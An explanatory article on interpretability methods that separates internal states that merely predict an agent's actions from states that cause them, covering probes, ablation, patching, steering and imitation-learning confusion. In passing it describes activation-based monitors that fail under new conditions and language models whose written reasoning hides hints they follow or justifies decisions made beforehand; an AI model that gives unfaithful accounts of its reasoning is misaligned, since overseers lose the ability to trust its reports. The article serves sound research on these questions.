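# Correlational and causal faithfulness: when an agent's internal state matches its behaviour without causing it

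## What it means for an agent to use an internal state

A trained agent computes many intermediate numbers between observing and acting, and researchers can often predict its next action from them. An internal state is correlationally faithful if what an observer reads from it matches what the agent does when nobody disturbs the agent. Causal faithfulness is a stronger property, which requires that setting the state to another value changes the behaviour in the way the state's supposed meaning predicts. A state can be correlationally faithful without being causally faithful, and researchers cannot tell whether this is so just by watching the agent run.

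Suppose an agent has learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Whenever it reaches a fork, a researcher records the activity inside its network and passes the record to a small classifier, which predicts whether the agent will go left or right. The classifier is right every time in a thousand mazes. This shows that the network contains, before the turn, enough information to tell which way the agent will go. The correct predictions don't establish that the agent stores a decision to go left and then acts on it, because the network might form "left" in one place, where the classifier finds it, and select the movement in another, directly from the picture of the maze.

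### From observation to action

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern agents, the policy is usually a neural network made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and its output for a particular input is called its activations. An internal state is all or part of the activations at a given point in the network. Often the part is a direction. If the activations form a vector h with a thousand entries, a direction is another vector w, also with a thousand entries, and the dot product w·h measures how far h extends along w.

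The classifier in the maze example is a probe, a simple model that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Most probes are linear. The researcher runs the agent, stores the activations, labels each record with what the agent did next, and fits the weights w and the constant b in

prediction = w·h + b

while the network itself stays as it was. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives as an early and influential example the work of Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2017 used linear classifiers to study a network's intermediate layers and called them probes.

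A quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Decodability depends on the kind of probe, since a more flexible model may extract information that a linear probe misses. Researchers who prefer linear probes rely on the rule of thumb that if a linear model can extract something, some later part of the system could probably read it out too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds this rule in both neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers in both fields have questioned it, and even if it holds, it doesn't tell the maze researcher whether later layers actually read the information.

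A causal graph sets out the alternatives. It has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first variable is a direct cause of the second. For the maze agent two graphs deserve attention. In a chain,

observation → state → action,

the picture of the maze determines the state and the state determines the turn. In a fork,

state ← observation → action,

the picture determines both, the turn by way of some other part of the network, and no arrow runs from the state to the turn. The observation is then a common cause of state and action. A real network may contain both routes at once, in which case the state has some influence on the turn, though less than its record as a predictor would suggest.

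### Seeing a value and setting it

Correlational faithfulness concerns the probability

P(action | state = z).

This is how often the agent takes the action on those occasions when the state happens to have the value z. Causal faithfulness concerns

P(action | do(state = z)),

the probability of the action when somebody forces the state to the value z, whatever the agent is looking at, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Forcing a value in this way is an intervention.

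The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates interventions with a gas grill. Normally the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match overrides that dependence. The new flame affects how the meat cooks but does not move the gas knob, because effects travel only forward along the arrows. By contrast, someone who sees a high flame on an ordinary day can infer that the knob is turned up. Similarly, someone who observes the state "left" in the maze agent learns something about the maze, and through it about everything else that depends on the maze, including the turn. Setting the state to "left" cuts the arrow that leads into it, so the maze stays as it was and only what lies downstream of the state can change.

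Suppose that the cheese lies to the left in half of the mazes and that the agent always turns towards it. Then P(left | state = "left") is 1 in both the chain and the fork. P(left | do(state = "left")) is still 1 in the chain, but it is ½ in the fork, because there the intervention does not change which way the agent turns. The causal effect, which is the difference in the probability of a left turn with and without the intervention, is therefore ½ in the chain and zero in the fork. It is better to test only the mazes in which the agent would otherwise turn right, since forcing the state in those mazes always produces a left turn in the chain and never does in the fork.

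Causal faithfulness requires more than a causal effect. If the agent stalls or wanders at random when the researcher sets the state to "left", the state (or the disturbance from setting it) has affected the behaviour, but not in the way the label implies.

If an alarm monitors an agent by reading an activation state that doesn't cause the agent's behaviour, it works only while something else keeps the state and the behaviour correlated, and a new situation may break that correlation. This risk is practical, since Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found in *Decodability is Not Causality* that, of the features a truthfulness probe weighted most heavily in one language model, only about one in eight were also among those to which the model's answers were most sensitive.

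### A plan that the agent acts on

Claims that a network "represents" something vary in strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, describes a range from the weak claim that one can extract a correlated signal to the strong claim that editing the signal steers the model. A useful definition has to specify which is meant. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, offer a definition that requires both. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and it rewards thinking ahead because a wrong push can be irreversible.

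They define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. Let z be the network's state now, let s be a situation that the agent may meet later, and let m be a simple model such as a logistic regression. The plan is causally represented if it meets two conditions:

1. Prediction. The model m, given z and s, predicts with sufficient accuracy, on average, the action that the agent will take when it gets to s.
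2. Causality. When a researcher modifies z, the agent's later actions change so that m, applied to the modified state, still predicts them.

The definition is strict largely because both conditions use the same m. A researcher may not use one reading of the state to predict the agent's behaviour and another to explain the effect of an edit. The edited agent must do what m predicts from the edited state, so an edit that merely makes the network malfunction does not count. In the maze, this means the agent must go left once an edit has changed the probe's output from "right" to "left".

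Both conditions come in degrees. Taufeeque and colleagues measure prediction with a standard accuracy score, and causality by the fraction of edits after which the agent acts as the edit implies. The two scores can differ widely. In their Sokoban network, one probe predicted fairly well but had a causal effect of only about 7%. The definition also does not specify how the network arrived at its plan. They reserve the word "search" for generating several candidate plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and a network could hold a causally represented plan without doing any of that.

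### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have three common ways of setting an internal state. Below, h is the state during an ordinary run and h′ is the researcher's replacement for it.

Ablation removes the state:

h′ = 0, or h′ = the average of h over many inputs.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. A researcher can also remove a single feature and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the feature has direction d and is present in the amount f, the edit changes the state h to h′ = h − f d. Tiwari and colleagues used this edit to test the features behind their truthfulness probe.

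Patching replaces the state with the one that the network had on another input:

h′ = h(x*), where x* is the other input.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the advantage of patching over ablation with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The activations carry many pieces of information, including that the text is in English, that it is about a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation disturbs all of them. In patching, the researcher instead copies in activations from "The Louvre is in". Only the landmark differs, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" shows that the copied activations carry the landmark or something computed from it. Using an Italian version of the original prompt would instead locate the activations that carry the prompt's language. Patching also works on agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving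 Policy Network* (2023), copying in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere could make an agent behave as if the cheese in its own maze had moved.

Steering adds a vector to the state:

h′ = h + αv.

The vector v gives the direction of the push and the number α its strength. A natural choice for v is the probe's own weight vector. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) uses it on networks that simulate video games, and counts the direction as functionally used if a larger α goes with a larger change in the network's predictions. This is a lenient test, since a hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network. Taufeeque and colleagues both ask for the right change and try to push no harder than necessary. Writing p for the probe's weight vector, they look for the smallest edit that brings the probe's reading h·p up to a chosen level α, which is

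h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

If the reading is already high enough, nothing happens. Otherwise the state moves along p just far enough for the reading to equal α.

Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the state. If the agent still turns left after the state is removed, the turn did not depend on it, at least while the rest of the network was intact. Steering tests whether the state is sufficient, by adding "left" where it was absent and checking whether the agent turns left. Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on which run supplies the activations. The network shows the behaviour on the clean input but not on the corrupted one. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, and shows which states are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and shows which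 states are sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising need not agree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. In one version, a component C produces the right output only if A and B are both active. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. In a second version, C needs only one of the two. Denoising either one then restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no visible effect, because C can still use the other. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment on this second circuit would wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither A nor B.

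Tests of sufficiency can also mislead about which states produce the behaviour. In another of their toy examples, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer carries "Nobel" forward to the next word, and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words into the answer. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to bring back "Prize", but only because that value already contains the head's contribution. A positive result in a late layer is therefore little evidence of which earlier states mattered. The interventions themselves can also go wrong, for instance by putting the network into a condition that never occurs in normal operation.

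### What each kind of evidence supports

Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels to seeing, doing and imagining. An example of an association question is what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. An intervention question is whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. A counterfactual question is whether the aspirin stopped my headache, given that I took it and the headache went.

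They also prove that the levels are distinct for almost all causal systems, in that no amount of data from one level settles the questions of the level above. The maze researcher who only watches is in the same position after a million mazes as after a thousand. Assumptions about the causal graph can sometimes bridge the gap, but they have to come from somewhere other than the observations.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Its running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

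| Level | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will hold against new attacks |
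| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from the lowest level is good enough for some purposes. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) trains probes to predict, just before an agent acts, whether it is about to need something from its memory. The paper describes its claims as "predictive rather than causal" and uses the findings to design a memory controller, which needs only a prediction to work.

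The step from intervention to counterfactual is harder to see, and it has to do with chance. A language model does not always choose the word with the highest score. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write the choice as

word = the one with the largest (score + noise),

where the noise is a fresh random number for each candidate word, drawn from a particular distribution (the Gumbel) that makes the formula reproduce the model's probabilities. To edit the model and generate new text is an intervention, and it tells us what the edited model tends to write. To ask how this very sentence would have read under the edit, one must first infer what noise could have produced the sentence and then hold that noise fixed while the edited model runs. The answer depends on how one describes the sampling, since two descriptions can agree about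 every intervention and still give different counterfactuals.

Networks are in one respect easier to study than patients with headaches, because a researcher who has a network's weights knows the equation for every activation. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who knows the underlying mechanisms can simply compute the answer to any causal question. With the noise fixed, the researcher can rerun the same maze with one number changed and see what would have happened. Causal questions about "refusal" or a "plan" are still difficult, because these are not variables in the network's code and nobody has the equations that connect them.

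For Heimersheim and Nanda, noising is enough to establish whether a state is necessary. Joshi and colleagues are stricter, treating necessity as a counterfactual claim that the output on a particular input would have been different without the state. They hold that an average over many prompts cannot establish this. The disagreement is smaller in practice, since they too recommend running both noising and denoising. Their caution is still useful because "the agent needs this state to turn left" may mean either that ablation lowers the rate of left turns or that the agent would not have made this left turn, in this maze, without the state.

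Researchers often blur such differences in their writing. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had shown. They graded the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use out of habit, without meaning to claim causation. The figure therefore measures how easily a reader could be misled, not how many findings are mistaken.

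### Other meanings of "faithfulness"

The word "faithful" is most familiar from research on chain-of-thought, the text in which a language model reasons step by step before it answers. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a chain of thought can be persuasive without being faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises a common test in which experimenters add a hint about the answer to the prompt. Models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

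*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving systems that write out their reasoning, with logic close to that of the maze case. It calls faithfulness behavioural when one can assess it from the written traces alone and mechanistic when it requires interventions. Suppose the system has written "lane keeping" and an experimenter overwrites it with "turn right". For the reasoning to be mechanistically faithful, the planned path must then turn right, and the camera images must have no other channel through which they could restore the original course. The paper shows that consistency between the reasoning and the action is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but does not guarantee it. Unlike in the maze case, the object under test is text that the system writes. A probe reads activations instead, and a model whose written explanations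 are unreliable may still have internal states that drive its actions exactly as their labels suggest.

In causal discovery, which tries to infer causal graphs from data, faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent in the data only where the graph requires it. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) summarises this as "no causation without correlation". The assumption fails when, for example, one variable affects another along two paths whose effects cancel exactly, so the influence is real but produces no correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats faithfulness as a methodological principle rather than a truth about causation. Probes raise the opposite concern, that a state correlated with an action, often very strongly, may not influence it.

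## How a state can match the action without causing it

A policy with two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Its observation x is −1 or +1 with equal chance. Both hidden units copy the observation, and the action depends only on the first:

u = x, v = x, a = sign(u).

Suppose a researcher records v and the action. Whenever v is +1, x is +1 as well, so u is +1 and the policy chooses +1:

P(a = +1 | v = +1) = 1.

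Now the researcher sets v to +1 by hand, whatever the observation. The unit u still copies x, which is +1 only half of the time:

P(a = +1 | do(v = +1)) = P(x = +1) = ½.

The undisturbed policy also chooses +1 half the time, so setting v has no causal effect. A second policy has the same two units but takes its action from v instead, so a = sign(v).

| Situation | First policy, a = sign(u) | Second policy, a = sign(v) |
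|---|---|---|
| x = −1, undisturbed | u = −1, v = −1, a = −1 | u = −1, v = −1, a = −1 |
| x = +1, undisturbed | u = +1, v = +1, a = +1 | u = +1, v = +1, a = +1 |
| x = −1, v set to +1 | a = −1 | a = +1 |
| x = +1, v set to −1 | a = +1 | a = −1 |

A recording of ordinary operation contains only the first two rows, where the policies are identical, and a longer recording only repeats those rows. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the general version for two variables. For any joint distribution, one can build a model in which the first variable causes the second and another in which the second causes the first.

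Training can produce something close to this pair. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small recurrent networks on a game of writing binary digits. At each step, chance decides whether the agent picks the digit or the game draws it at random, and the agent earns a reward if the sequence ends in 101. A linear probe could decode how much of the pattern was complete. Allchin then edited the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the agent's choice changed as the rules of the game implied. Across five networks trained from different random seeds, the choice changed as implied in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4–7% for edits of the same size along a random direction. Three networks were above the random level and two were at it. Those two may still use the state in some form that the edit missed, but the probe results alone did not show that the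 networks would differ so much.

### Four routes to idle agreement

A state is idle if it predicts the action without influencing it. The simplest way this can happen is for the state and the action to share a common cause, as in the fork of the maze example (state ← observation → action) and in the first policy.

The robot policy π0.5 is a likely example. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* used a linear probe on an early layer to recover how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. The paper then shifted the activations until the probe's reading was a fifth of the task further on. If the policy used this signal, the robot should have moved as it would at that later point. It didn't, and probes on later layers showed no trace of the shift. The camera images can explain both the signal and the movement, since they show how far the task has progressed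 and where the arm has to go next. The probe's reading also hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, which suggests that it depended on the scene alone. The test covered only one direction in one layer, on five demonstrations, so π0.5 may well track progress elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the decoded state and the output, so the common cause need not be the observation itself.

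A state can also agree with the action because the network computes it from the decision:

observation → decision → action, and decision → state.

The clearest cases are models that explain themselves in writing. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained driving models to produce their reasoning and their action in either order. If "scene" stands for the camera images and the instruction together, the two orders are

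p(reasoning, action | scene) = p(reasoning | scene) · p(action | reasoning, scene),

p(reasoning, action | scene) = p(action | scene) · p(reasoning | action, scene).

When the model writes its reasoning before choosing an action, the reasoning strongly influences the choice. Replacing it with a fixed text that did not fit the scene reduced the model's F1 score on navigation decisions, which combines precision and recall, from 72.14% to 11.84%. Keeping the model's own reasoning but randomly reversing the directions in it reduced the score to 16.80%. When the model chooses the action first and explains it afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice, even though it may fit the action perfectly.

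Activations recorded late in a model's reasoning raise the same difficulty. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe applied after the model has explained itself may recover only what the explanation already states, so agreement between the probe and the explanation does not show that the stated reason existed beforehand. The point at which the decision forms seems to vary. In the policy that *Why2Speak* examined, the decision became decodable late in the reasoning. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could in some cases decode a language model's decision to call a tool before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the decoded direction reversed the behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the reversed decision. In such cases, much of what a probe finds partway through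 the reasoning could be an effect of the decision.

The third route runs through the world outside the agent. Two features of the environment go together, and the network represents both but acts on only one:

idle state ← feature 1 ← environment → feature 2 → used state → action.

*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may use the bowl's position to choose where to reach, and it will still grasp the cup every time. If it also represents the cup's position but doesn't use it, that representation predicts the reach just as well as its representation of the bowl.

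*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The coin's position and the end of the level were the same in training, so a researcher who decoded the coin's position from an agent's internal state would have predicted its course very well. The agents may not even have had an internal state that represented the coin. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that its own CoinRun agent did not. A probe labelled "coin" could still have succeeded on the training levels by detecting where the level ended.

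It sometimes helps to look for moments when the two features differ. While a language model reasons toward an answer, its activations may encode its eventual answer or only the word it is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates these possibilities by probing the activations just before the model mentions a wrong candidate answer, when the next word and the final answer usually differ.

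Finally, the environment may leave only one sensible action. In a corridor that leads right, every reasonable agent goes right, and for any state z

P(right | state = z) = P(right) = 1.

A decoded plan to go right then matches the behaviour without being correlated with it, because the action never varies. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes the same problem for a robot inferring a person's goal. In one example, a person would move right whatever their goal, so the move carries no information. The robot learns more by looking for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently. Probes should likewise be tested at forks, because a high score earned mostly in corridors means little, and their scores should be compared with that of a constant guess. Interventions should also be made at forks,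 because a state that steers the agent there may have no effect in a corridor.

### Why adjusting for the observation does not help

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they often try to remove the influence of a common cause by statistical adjustment. They compare cases in which the common cause has the same value, and then average over its values. For the two-unit policy the formula would be

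P(a | do(v)) = Σₓ P(a | v, x) · P(x).

To evaluate it for v = +1, the researcher needs P(a = +1 | v = +1, x = −1), the probability of the action when the observation is −1 and v is +1. No recording contains such a case, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. A regression doesn't get round this. The equation

a = b·u + (1 − b)·v

fits every recording exactly, whatever the value of b. With b = 1 it credits everything to u, and with b = 0 everything to v.

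The same holds for any deterministic network, because the observation fixes every activation. (For an agent with memory, "observation" here means the whole history.) The researcher never sees the same observation with two different states. Adjusting for only a summary of the observation, such as which side the cheese is on, lets the state vary, but the rest of the observation then varies too, and any part of it may cause the action.

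*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) shows with trained agents how to obtain cases that ordinary operation never supplies. The agents walked through a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, corresponded to the side of the reward, and agent B had trained on all four combinations. In ordinary mazes with the reward on the left, both went left with probability 0.996. When the researchers set the reward's side independently of the floor and placed it on the left, B still went left with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536, because it was following the floor. The researchers calculated these figures with the adjustment formula, but they got the missing cases by altering the mazes. The variables in this experiment were features of the maze, but the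 same arithmetic applies to internal states.

Randomness in the policy does not necessarily help show whether a state causes the action. Suppose the agent draws its action at random and then computes a state from that action. The state and action will vary together even when the observation is fixed, so adjusting for the observation will make the state look like a cause of the action when it isn't one. The randomness has to enter at the state itself, before the decision, where it is in effect an intervention on the state.

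### What a change of environment can settle

Moving the reward in the T-maze showed which feature of the world each agent followed. Intervening on the world in this way can also help test whether an internal state steers the agent. If a state tracks the coin's position after the coin has moved, but the agent runs to the end of the level anyway, that state does not steer the agent, at least in those levels.

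Continued agreement is harder to interpret. It rules out an accidental pairing of the features that were varied, but the state and the action may still share a cause, or the network may compute the state from the decision. No environment helps with the two-unit policies, because u and v always copy x.

Behaviour in the new environment can be ambiguous as well. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent, trained with the coin at the right-hand end, still collected it in 59.13% of levels after it had moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of the coins lay on the way, so the agent may have picked them up in passing, though it may also have had a slight interest in coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* made a similar comparison by counting how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Its agents also missed the real coin less often than they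 would have if they had been completely indifferent to it.

Changing the environment during training, by contrast, produces a different policy. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent collected coins anywhere in the level. This is a useful remedy, but it provides no evidence about the internal states of the agent trained with a fixed coin.

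### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A learning algorithm can face the same ambiguity as a researcher with a probe. In imitation learning, a network trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example of how this goes wrong. A network learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This fails on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A network trained with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

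De Haan and colleagues reproduced this pattern in experiments by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, networks with the extra input were better at predicting the expert's moves on held-out recordings but worse at playing. The researchers also cited an earlier driving study, in which networks given the car's past positions predicted the expert better than networks without them, but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

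Switching on the brake light would make the imitator brake but not the expert, so the light passes a causal test in the imitator. The recordings of the expert fitted two causal graphs equally well, and the training algorithm selected the wrong one for the expert.

De Haan and colleagues addressed the problem by intervening. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives 2ⁿ candidate policies for n inputs. To find the correct inputs, they either let some of these policies act and kept the inputs that went with high reward, or asked the expert what to do where the policies disagreed. A few tens of trial runs were enough on two simple control tasks. The method needs each input to represent one thing. Results were worse when they rotated the three numbers describing the state in one task, so that each mixed causes with irrelevant information. They also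 ruled out a standard algorithm for inferring causal graphs from passive recordings, because its assumptions did not hold in their setting.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) objected to the causal diagnosis. They argued that confounding requires an unrecorded common cause, whereas here the learner sees everything, so plain imitation would recover the expert's behaviour given unlimited data covering every situation. They blamed limited data or too restricted a network, made worse by feedback. For example, if a car brakes by mistake, its next input shows that it has just braked, and so it brakes again. This correction is fair and matters for the choice of remedy. But for internal states, the data cannot cover every situation, because a deterministic network will never produce an observation paired with the wrong state, however long it runs.

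Later work has found that the problem takes several forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied policies that take the recent past as input and learn to repeat their last action. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how predictable a robot's action is from its previous one. Older policies, trained by regression, were more predictable than the human demonstrators. Modern diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, were less predictable than the demonstrators and made too little use of the past. Torne and colleagues trained them to predict past actions along with future ones, and success rates rose about threefold. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this does not always help, and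 that part of the benefit came from Torne and colleagues' decision to freeze the part of the network that processes images. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to keep the network's attention on what matters.

The clearest recent case is in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026). A large robot policy proposes an action b, a human operator takes over and performs h instead, and a small network learns the correction h − b. Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network also receives b as an input, learning the correction is exactly the same problem as learning the operator's whole action from scratch, however much data there is. This is because the network can output f − b for any function f of its inputs, and adding b to that gives f. They therefore withhold b from the small network. When a robot had to insert a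 plug into a socket, the complete system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data.

Removing an input works when someone knows which input is causing the problem. Guo and colleagues note that each known form of causal confusion has so far needed either its own fix or a general but burdensome one, which is to ask the expert during operation. They regard all these forms as a persistent risk of imitation learning.

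### When agreement is enough

Agreement supports a causal conclusion when the researcher also knows enough about how the network is built. In the two-unit policy, the formula a = sign(u) shows that v has no effect on the action. In a large network, though, almost no weight is exactly zero, and working out a state's influence from the weights usually means computing what the network would do under an intervention.

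The architecture can be enough by itself if every path from the observation to the action runs through the state. Let h be such a state, so that a = g(h) for some function g. Suppose that observation x₁ produces h₁ and action a₁, while x₂ produces h₂ and a₂. If a researcher copies h₂ into the network while it is looking at x₁, the rest of the network computes g(h₂), which is a₂. Ordinary operation has already shown the result of the patch. In general,

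P(a | do(h = z)) = P(a | h = z)

for every value z that occurs in ordinary operation.

A complete layer often meets this condition, because each layer is computed from the one before. So does the complete memory of a recurrent agent if, as in the agents that Déletang and colleagues describe, the action depends only on the memory. Some care is needed about what counts as complete. In a language model the layer has to include the activations at every word that later computation can still consult. Many networks, π0.5 among them, add what a layer computes to what went into it,

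zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ(zᵢ),

and then only the sum zᵢ₊₁ is a bottleneck, since zᵢ bypasses fᵢ. The argument also covers only the next action. Déletang and colleagues observe that an agent can store information in its surroundings, for instance in where it stands, and later actions can depend on that without its having passed through the memory.

None of this applies to a single direction within the layer. The two-unit policies have a hidden layer h = (u, v). In both, the whole layer is a bottleneck, and setting it to (+1, +1) produces the action +1. A probe that reads v picks out the direction (0, 1). Setting v to +1 when x = −1 gives the layer the value (−1, +1), which no observation produces, so ordinary operation does not determine g there. At that value, the first policy outputs −1 and the second outputs +1.

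The same thing happens in a larger layer. Its state h has a component along the probe's direction and a remainder r. The action is a function of both, so r provides a second path from the observation to the action. A layer that wholly determines the action can therefore contain a direction that predicts the action perfectly but has no influence on it. A designer can close the second path by making the layer a single number wide. The direction is then the whole layer, and observing the agent shows how that number affects the action.

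## How an accurate probe can read a direction the network ignores

Whether a probe picks out a direction that the network uses depends partly on how the researcher fits it. Suppose the target is a number f, such as how many steps the maze agent still has to take. Least squares chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the total squared error over n recordings,

Σⱼ (w·hⱼ + b − fⱼ)².

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights,

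Σⱼ (w·hⱼ + b − fⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where the researcher chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives least squares again. When the target is a category, such as left or right, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, with or without the same penalty. None of these formulas mentions the network's output. A direction that later layers ignore is as good as one they use, provided it predicts equally well.

Brain researchers ran into a related problem with their own decoders. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels,

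x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d,

where s is the brain signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The best decoder computes x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains none of the signal, because the decoder needs it to cancel the heartbeat. In another of their examples, the optimal classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who took large weights as a guide to where a brain function resides could cut in the wrong place. Similarly, the weights that are best for reading a quantity from a network need not be a good vector to add when changing it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists these as separate hypotheses, one about measuring a concept with a linear probe and one about modifying it with a steering vector.

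### Two checks on a probe's accuracy

A probe with a high score may have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To test for this, a researcher can train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this for a Sokoban network that keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. For each square, the probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input improved the board probes considerably but hardly helped the activation probes, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square. For language-model agents, the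 equivalent baseline is a probe on whatever an outsider can see, and *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* compares its probes with ones that use only the visible text and metadata.

The comparison shows that the network has partly extracted the answer. This need not be a result of training, since even an untrained network transforms its input, and the transformation may make the answer easier for a linear probe to read. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that a linear probe could identify parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a language network whose context-processing layers were untrained. Probes on the two trained layers they studied reached 97.2% and 96.6%.

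Their main proposal was a second check, the control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 parts of speech, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real and the random tags its selectivity. On the first trained layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its success with the real one is little evidence about the network. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point.

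The random labels have to suit the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so one control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. Its control probes scored at chance, while nearly all its real probes scored close to 100%.

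*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise of control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The activations also carry each word's identity, which is all the random tag depends on. The paper's own method, which uses prompts to extract the information, reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although its other tests had suggested the opposite.

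A probe could score perfectly on both checks even if the network did not use what the probe finds. The two-unit policies would get identical scores on both, yet only one of them acts on v. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property, but selectivity cannot show whether the network uses that property.

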